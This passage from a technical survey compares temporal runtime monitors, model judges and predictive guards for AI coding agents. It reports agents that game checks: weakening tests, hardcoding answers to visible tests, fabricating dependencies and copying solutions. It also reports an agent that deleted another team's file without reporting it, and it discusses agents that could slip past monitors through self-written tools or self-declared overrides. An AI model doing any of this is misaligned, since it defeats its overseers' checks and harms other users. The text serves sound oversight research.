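Replaying old traces is faster, because a team can test a new rule on months of records in minutes. Xiao and colleagues replayed ContrAgent's customer-service contracts on recorded runs from 23 models. For 19 of the models, the contracts flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs, and the highest rate was 4.5%. A team can see false alarms in the log, but a missed violation looks the same as a harmless run, so the team also needs traces that it knows to be violations. It can write these by hand if the logs contain none.

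The size of the trial matters too. If a rule causes no false alarms in 300 independent harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day, that rate would wrongly block about 100 of them.

### The cost of writing and reviewing rules

Kamath and colleagues point out that writing formal rules takes expertise that many teams lack. Language models reduce the expertise needed, but people still must review the results. ContextCov produced an average of 66 checks per project from instruction files of about 125 lines. At five minutes per check, which is probably optimistic for rules about order, a review would take five and a half hours. ContextCov keeps later reviews short by regenerating only the checks whose text or headings have changed. However, even a small change to one rule can create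 a deadlock with an unchanged rule, so the team should repeat the conflict checks and the replay on the whole set.

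## How well temporal rules fit open-ended work

Temporal rules take effort to write and review, and they repay it only if they suit the way agents work. An agent may need three edits or thirty, and it may finish the task in a way that nobody expected. The case for governing such work with ordering rules has four premises:

1. Many important duties concern the order of actions.
2. The agent's tool calls show that order.
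3. A rule that forbids only bad orders leaves the agent free to choose among the rest.
4. After a refusal, an agent can find a permitted way to continue.

Each premise is true of some tasks and false of others.

### Why constraints leave more freedom than a workflow

The argument about freedom comes from van der Aalst and colleagues, who designed the workflow system DECLARE. Unlike a conventional workflow, which permits only the paths its designer thought to list, DECLARE permits any path that doesn't break a constraint.

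Temporal rules can leave an agent more freedom than a fixed sequence does. Suppose a coding agent edits, tests, builds, pushes and deploys exactly once each, in any of 120 possible orders, and the tests pass. A fixed sequence permits one order. The rule "run tests before deploying" permits 60, and a stricter rule that also forbids editing between the test and the deploy permits 40. Some of those 40 are foolish, such as deploying before building, but the owners can add a rule against that without choosing the whole sequence.

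Van der Aalst and colleagues describe three kinds of flexibility:

- *Defer*: people make a decision during the work instead of at design time, as when a doctor repeats an X-ray.
- *Change*: people revise the rules while cases are open. Suppose a hospital starts to require an X-ray before a sling. DECLARE replays each patient's history under the new rules and applies them only if the history complies. A patient who already has a sling but no X-ray stays under the old rules.
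- *Deviate*: people ignore an optional constraint after a warning. A young, mobile patient with a minor fracture may not need rehabilitation after surgery, so the specialist can close the case without it.

Pesic, Schonenberg and colleagues, in *Constraint-Based Workflow Models*, stress the need for change, because even flexible constraints may stop matching the business they describe.

Deferring decisions works as well for agents as for doctors, but deviating from optional rules does not. DECLARE warns a specialist who is responsible for the patient, while a warning to an agent goes to the same model whose choices the rule was meant to limit. An optional rule is then little more than another instruction in the prompt, so a person should usually decide whether to deviate.

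### A documentation change that needs no tests

The stricter test rule treats all edits alike. If an agent passes the tests, corrects a typo in the user guide and tries to deploy, the monitor refuses, although the program hasn't changed. With a test suite that takes an hour, this is an expensive typo. A better formula removes most of the problem:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to \neg(\neg\mathit{test\_pass}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{edit\_code}))$$

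Now only a code edit requires a new test. An agent that edits only documentation can deploy without running any tests, on the assumption that the code passed them before the run began.

The event record now has to separate code from documentation, and file names are only a rough guide. For example, some projects run the examples in their documentation as tests. The owners could list the folders that contain only documentation and count every other edit as a code edit. Listing a folder by mistake could still let an untested change through, but forgetting to list one would only cause an unnecessary test run.

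The rule that compares commits has the same weakness, because correcting the typo creates a new commit that has never passed the tests. A monitor could avoid this by comparing fingerprints of only the code files.

### An urgent rollback after a failed build

Suppose a deploy has broken an online shop's checkout. The agent tries a quick fix, the build fails, and the agent decides to restore yesterday's version. The rule "Never push after a failed build" was meant to keep broken code out of the shop, but here it forbids the push that would remove it. This is true even if a successful build lifts the ban, because no build has succeeded since the failure.

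The owners care about whether the version being pushed has built successfully, so the formula should refer to that version:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall v\,(\mathit{push}(v) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{build\_ok}(v))$$

Here $v$ has to be a fingerprint of the files rather than a commit identifier, because undoing a change in Git normally creates a new commit even if the files are identical to yesterday's. The monitor's history must also include yesterday's build, which a new session or a 24-hour window may exclude.

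Even this formula can't settle every rollback. If a colleague's changes have arrived in the meantime, nobody has ever built the restored combination. The old version may also fail to work with a database that the new version has altered. Someone has to weigh the risk of pushing against a longer outage, and the rule can leave room for that judgement:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall v\,(\mathit{push}(v) \to (\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{build\_ok}(v) \vee \mathsf{O}_{[0,15\mathrm{min}]}\,\mathit{override}(v)))$$

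Only a person should be able to produce the *override* event. If the agent could declare an emergency itself, it could bypass the rule whenever a build failed.

### A tool that the agent makes during the run

Coding agents often write their own tools. If an agent deploys through a script it has just written, the log may contain no *deploy* event, and no change to the formula can help. Ferrando's proof that a monitor prevents violations also assumes that every effect passes through an installed checkpoint, but the effects of such a script don't.

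A cautious monitor could treat any unknown tool as the worst case. Under the stricter test rule, it would count a new script as a possible edit and a possible deploy, but never as a passing test. This would be safe but nearly unusable, because agents often write small scripts to find bugs, and the monitor would block them while the code was untested, which is when the agent needs them.

This caution is practical when the agent's environment doesn't contain the live server's password, because the monitor then only has to count a new script as a possible edit. Before an agent adds a tool that does have access to the live server, a person can decide which events the tool should produce.

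### An agent that weakens a test

Suppose a test expects a 10% discount and the agent's code gives 8%. The agent changes the expected value to 8%, the test passes, and the agent deploys. The order of events is correct. A separate event for changes to test files makes the problem visible:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to \neg(\neg\mathit{test\_review}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{edit\_test}))$$

This rule blocks a deploy if the agent has changed a test and nobody has reviewed the tests since. Banning the agent from changing tests would be too strict, because the shop may have lowered its discount, making the old test wrong. Someone who knows what the discount should be has to judge whether the change was right.

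Running the original tests on a build server stops this trick but not every shortcut. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents received a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A hidden set tested the same features in combination, as the specification required. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

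$$\Delta = s_{\mathrm{visible}} - s_{\mathrm{hidden}}$$

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the gap was still roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. In one run, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. The gap grew by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely.

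Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. That seems too broad, since a program written in good faith can also have bugs that appear only when features interact. The distinction hardly matters for a deploy rule, because in both cases the monitor records *test_pass* for a program that doesn't work.

Two other studies describe different shortcuts. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), tests passed because an agent had created its own replacement for a missing software component. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but did not eliminate it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of runs, and that those runs succeeded more often than average. A monitor could help with the second shortcut, because retrieving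 an existing solution is a visible action that a rule can forbid.

Cheating rates vary widely between current models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant.

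The test covers more than gaming a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Temporal rules suit this case well because "check who is using a file before deleting it" and "file a report before finishing" both specify the order of actions.

### Whether a refused agent can recover

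In the experiments, blocking led to modest gains under Agent-C but fewer correct answers for most models under AgentLTL. Much depends on whether the agent has a permitted next step and can find it. After the typo, the agent only has to rerun the tests, but in the rollback case it may have no permitted way to restore the shop without a person's help.

DECLARE shows its users which activities they may start next, instead of only refusing the ones they may not. A companion program can rank these activities by their results in similar past cases, for example by which one led to the fastest finish. ContrAgent gives agents some of this help when its refusals name the next step.

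The monitor must also allow a corrected request after a refusal. In scripted tests of Ferrando's system, the monitors blocked a report that contained a secret and then allowed a public version. The script chose the second request, so the result isn't evidence that a model would have submitted an acceptable version after the refusal.

### The study in which test-first instructions increased regressions

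*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) found that a coding agent caused more regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work, when it was told to follow test-driven development. In test-driven development, programmers write a test before the code that should pass it. The finding seems to suggest that rules about testing can backfire.

The experiment used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model that the researchers had compressed to run on consumer hardware. It attempted 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects, under three sets of instructions:

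- the default prompt;
- the default prompt plus a test-first procedure;
- a test-first approach with 20 lines of short instructions and a map showing which tests relate to which source files.

The regression rate is the share of previously passing tests that the agent's patches broke. Alonso and colleagues also list five tasks with especially severe regressions, which makes it possible to recalculate the rates without them:

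| Instructions | Patches | Bugs fixed | Tests broken | Regression rate | Rate without the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86 | 31 | 562 of 9,245 | 6.08% | 1.84% |
| Test-first procedure | 75 | 31 | 799 of 8,040 | 9.94% | 1.59% |
| Test-first with map | 74 | 29 | 155 of 8,536 | 1.82% | 1.74% |

Without those five tasks, the differences almost disappear. On one of them, the test-first patch broke all 352 tests and the default patch broke four. On another, the default patch broke all 322 and the test-first patch broke four. Two more tasks added 251 broken tests to the test-first total, but the agent produced no patch for either with the default prompt, so the two prompts can't be compared on them. The five tasks are on the list because they went badly, so the last column isn't a better estimate of the true rates, but the headline result does depend on a handful of patches.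 The researchers ran no significance tests, and they note that frontier models may behave differently.

Vaughan's *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse* applies the result to a common line in instruction files, "always run the tests before committing", but the study didn't test that instruction. The test-first prompt told the agent to write tests and then implement the change. The instructions with the lowest regression rate told it to fix the bug, look up the related tests in the map, run them and repair any failures. If the result holds up, it favours telling an agent *which* tests to run.

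It is also weak evidence about enforcement. Instructions take up space in the model's context, which was 32,000 tokens in this case, and Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long procedure displaced code the model needed. A monitor adds nothing to the context until it refuses a call. The paper doesn't report how often the agent followed the procedure, so the extra regressions may have come from obeying it or from ignoring it.

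An enforced rule that required a successful run of the tests before a deploy would have blocked the worst patches, such as one that broke all 352 tests. The study can't show whether the agent would then have repaired the patch or given up.

### A workflow, a monitor and a judge on the same task

Suppose an agent has to repair the shop's checkout and release the fix. In a *fixed workflow*, an ordinary program controls the steps. It gets a code change from the model, runs the tests, builds and deploys the new version, and notifies the team. Because the program controls when to deploy, the model can't deploy too early unless it has another route to the server.

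A workflow can also carry out duties that a monitor can't enforce by refusing calls. For example, the workflow program itself notifies the team, unless it crashes first. Van der Aalst and colleagues concede that a conventional workflow suits strictly procedural work better than a list of constraints does. Releasing software is often such work. They also concede that constraints become hard to read when many of them interact.

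An agent looking for a bug may need to read a log, add a line that prints a value, run one test, and abandon its first theory. Nobody can plan these steps in advance. Temporal monitors are best suited to this kind of work because their rules apply to whatever steps the agent takes, including ones the owners never imagined. They also give the same verdict every time on the same events. Temporal rules are easy to combine with a fixed release program. The agent can work freely under a few temporal rules, then hand its finished change to the program for release.

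A *model judge* can detect problems that nobody defined as an event, such as a changed discount that contradicts the task, or a compiler that only looks up answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to find cheating in its evaluations. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. It still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss cases. Missed cases are acceptable when estimating how often agents cheat, but a gate in front of the live server has to catch each individual case.

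### ProbGuard's predictions from earlier runs

Some violations are unavoidable by the time a monitor can recognise them. A rule against collisions is of little use to a car that can no longer brake. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, therefore present a monitor that estimates the risk of a future violation. It works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a *state*.
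2. The developers record runs of the agent and count how often each state follows another.
3. The counts become probabilities. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.
4. During a new run, ProbGuard looks up the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from here. If this falls below a threshold $\theta$, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt.

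Thirty runs can easily miss a rare event, and a raw count of zero would make that event look impossible. For household agents, ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every transition that could happen:

$$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is how often state $s_j$ followed $s_i$, $n_i$ is the number of recorded steps from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that could follow it.

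Wang and Wei didn't test coding agents, but an invented example shows how the prediction would work. Suppose that when the tests are out of date, the agent's next important step is a passing test in 70% of cases, another edit in 20% and an untested deploy in 10%. When the tests are up to date, it edits in half of the cases and deploys safely in the other half, which ends the run. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of an eventual untested deploy from these two states:

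$$x = 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.7y, \qquad y = 0.5x$$

The solution is $x \approx 0.22$ and $y \approx 0.11$, so the run stays safe with a probability of about 78% after an edit and 89% immediately after the tests pass. With $\theta = 0.8$, ProbGuard would warn the agent after every edit. With $\theta = 0.9$, it would also warn the agent immediately after the tests passed. A temporal monitor would refuse the untested deploy only when the agent attempted it, and would not disturb the other runs.

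Prediction would help a coding agent more when there is no specific tool call to refuse. For example, an agent that has failed the same test eight times may be about to exhaust its budget and leave the work half finished. A model learned from earlier runs could trigger a warning while enough of the budget remains to undo the changes.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, using 30 recorded runs for each task:

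| Response | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |

Warnings were clearly better than stopping the agent at the same threshold, because it often changed its plan after a warning and still finished the task. But they prevented only about two thirds of the unsafe runs, which isn't enough for a rule that must never fail.

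They also tested simulated driving, with a conventional driving system in place of a language model. At $\theta = 0.3$, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. The earliest average warning, 38.66 seconds ahead, came at $\theta = 0.7$, but the false-alarm rate there was 100%, so the warnings did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

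The method also requires each state to contain all the history that matters. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang and Wei do this by adding the state of a small automaton to each state of the chain, much as the coding example adds "tests up to date". Thirty runs are too few for a formal bound on the error, which Wang and Wei calculate would take at least 185. ProbGuard also doesn't update its counts during use, so a team that switches to a new model should record new runs.

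The four methods cope differently with the difficult cases:

| Case | Fixed workflow | Temporal monitor | Model judge | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation change | runs the tests unless it has a separate branch | allows it if events distinguish code from documentation | can recognise a harmless change | needs a state for it |
| Urgent rollback | needs a rollback branch | needs a rule about versions, or an override | can weigh the outage, but may misjudge it | has few similar runs to learn from |
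| New tool | keeps it out of the release steps | misses it if no event shows its effect | can read the script if the record contains it | misses it if no chosen fact changes |
| Weakened test | deploys if the test passes | can require a review | can compare the change with the task | needs a fact about test changes |

### Several formalisms together

Ferrando argued in October 2026 that each rule should have the kind of monitor that suits it. The proposed system, AgenticRV, gives each monitor only the information it needs and translates its output into a shared set of verdicts: permit, reject, inconclusive or error. A separate policy then determines what the system does. In the main experiment, one rejection was enough to block a call.

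The experiment used an incident-response workflow. A temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair, and it rejected reports labeled "secret". A second monitor, an ordinary program, checked each report's destination and searched its text for a secret key. The scripts contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones.

The temporal monitor alone let through two unsafe requests: a report to an unapproved address and a secret report with the wrong label. The content monitor alone let through two others, a repair without approval and a repair with an outdated approval. Together the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed every safe one. Ferrando designed the cases so that each monitor would miss something, so the result shows that each can catch what the other misses, but not how much combining them would help in ordinary use.

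For the shop's coding agent, a judge could assess the weakened test while a temporal monitor enforces the review rule, without relying on the judge to track it. Each time the agent changes a test, the judge compares the change with the task to decide whether it is legitimate, and passes doubtful cases to a person to decide. An approval is recorded as the event *test_review*, and the monitor guarantees that no deploy happens without this review.

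The judge can still be wrong, and combining methods doesn't remove their weaknesses. Dantas and colleagues found no approach among their 38 studies that avoided both missed violations and false alarms, scaled to large tasks, captured the meaning of the rules and kept the agent useful. They rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

More monitors also mean more refusals. If three independent checks each refuse 2% of harmless deploys, together they refuse $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9%. A team can limit this by letting only its most precise checks, such as the rule about tested versions, block calls, and having the others trigger a review.
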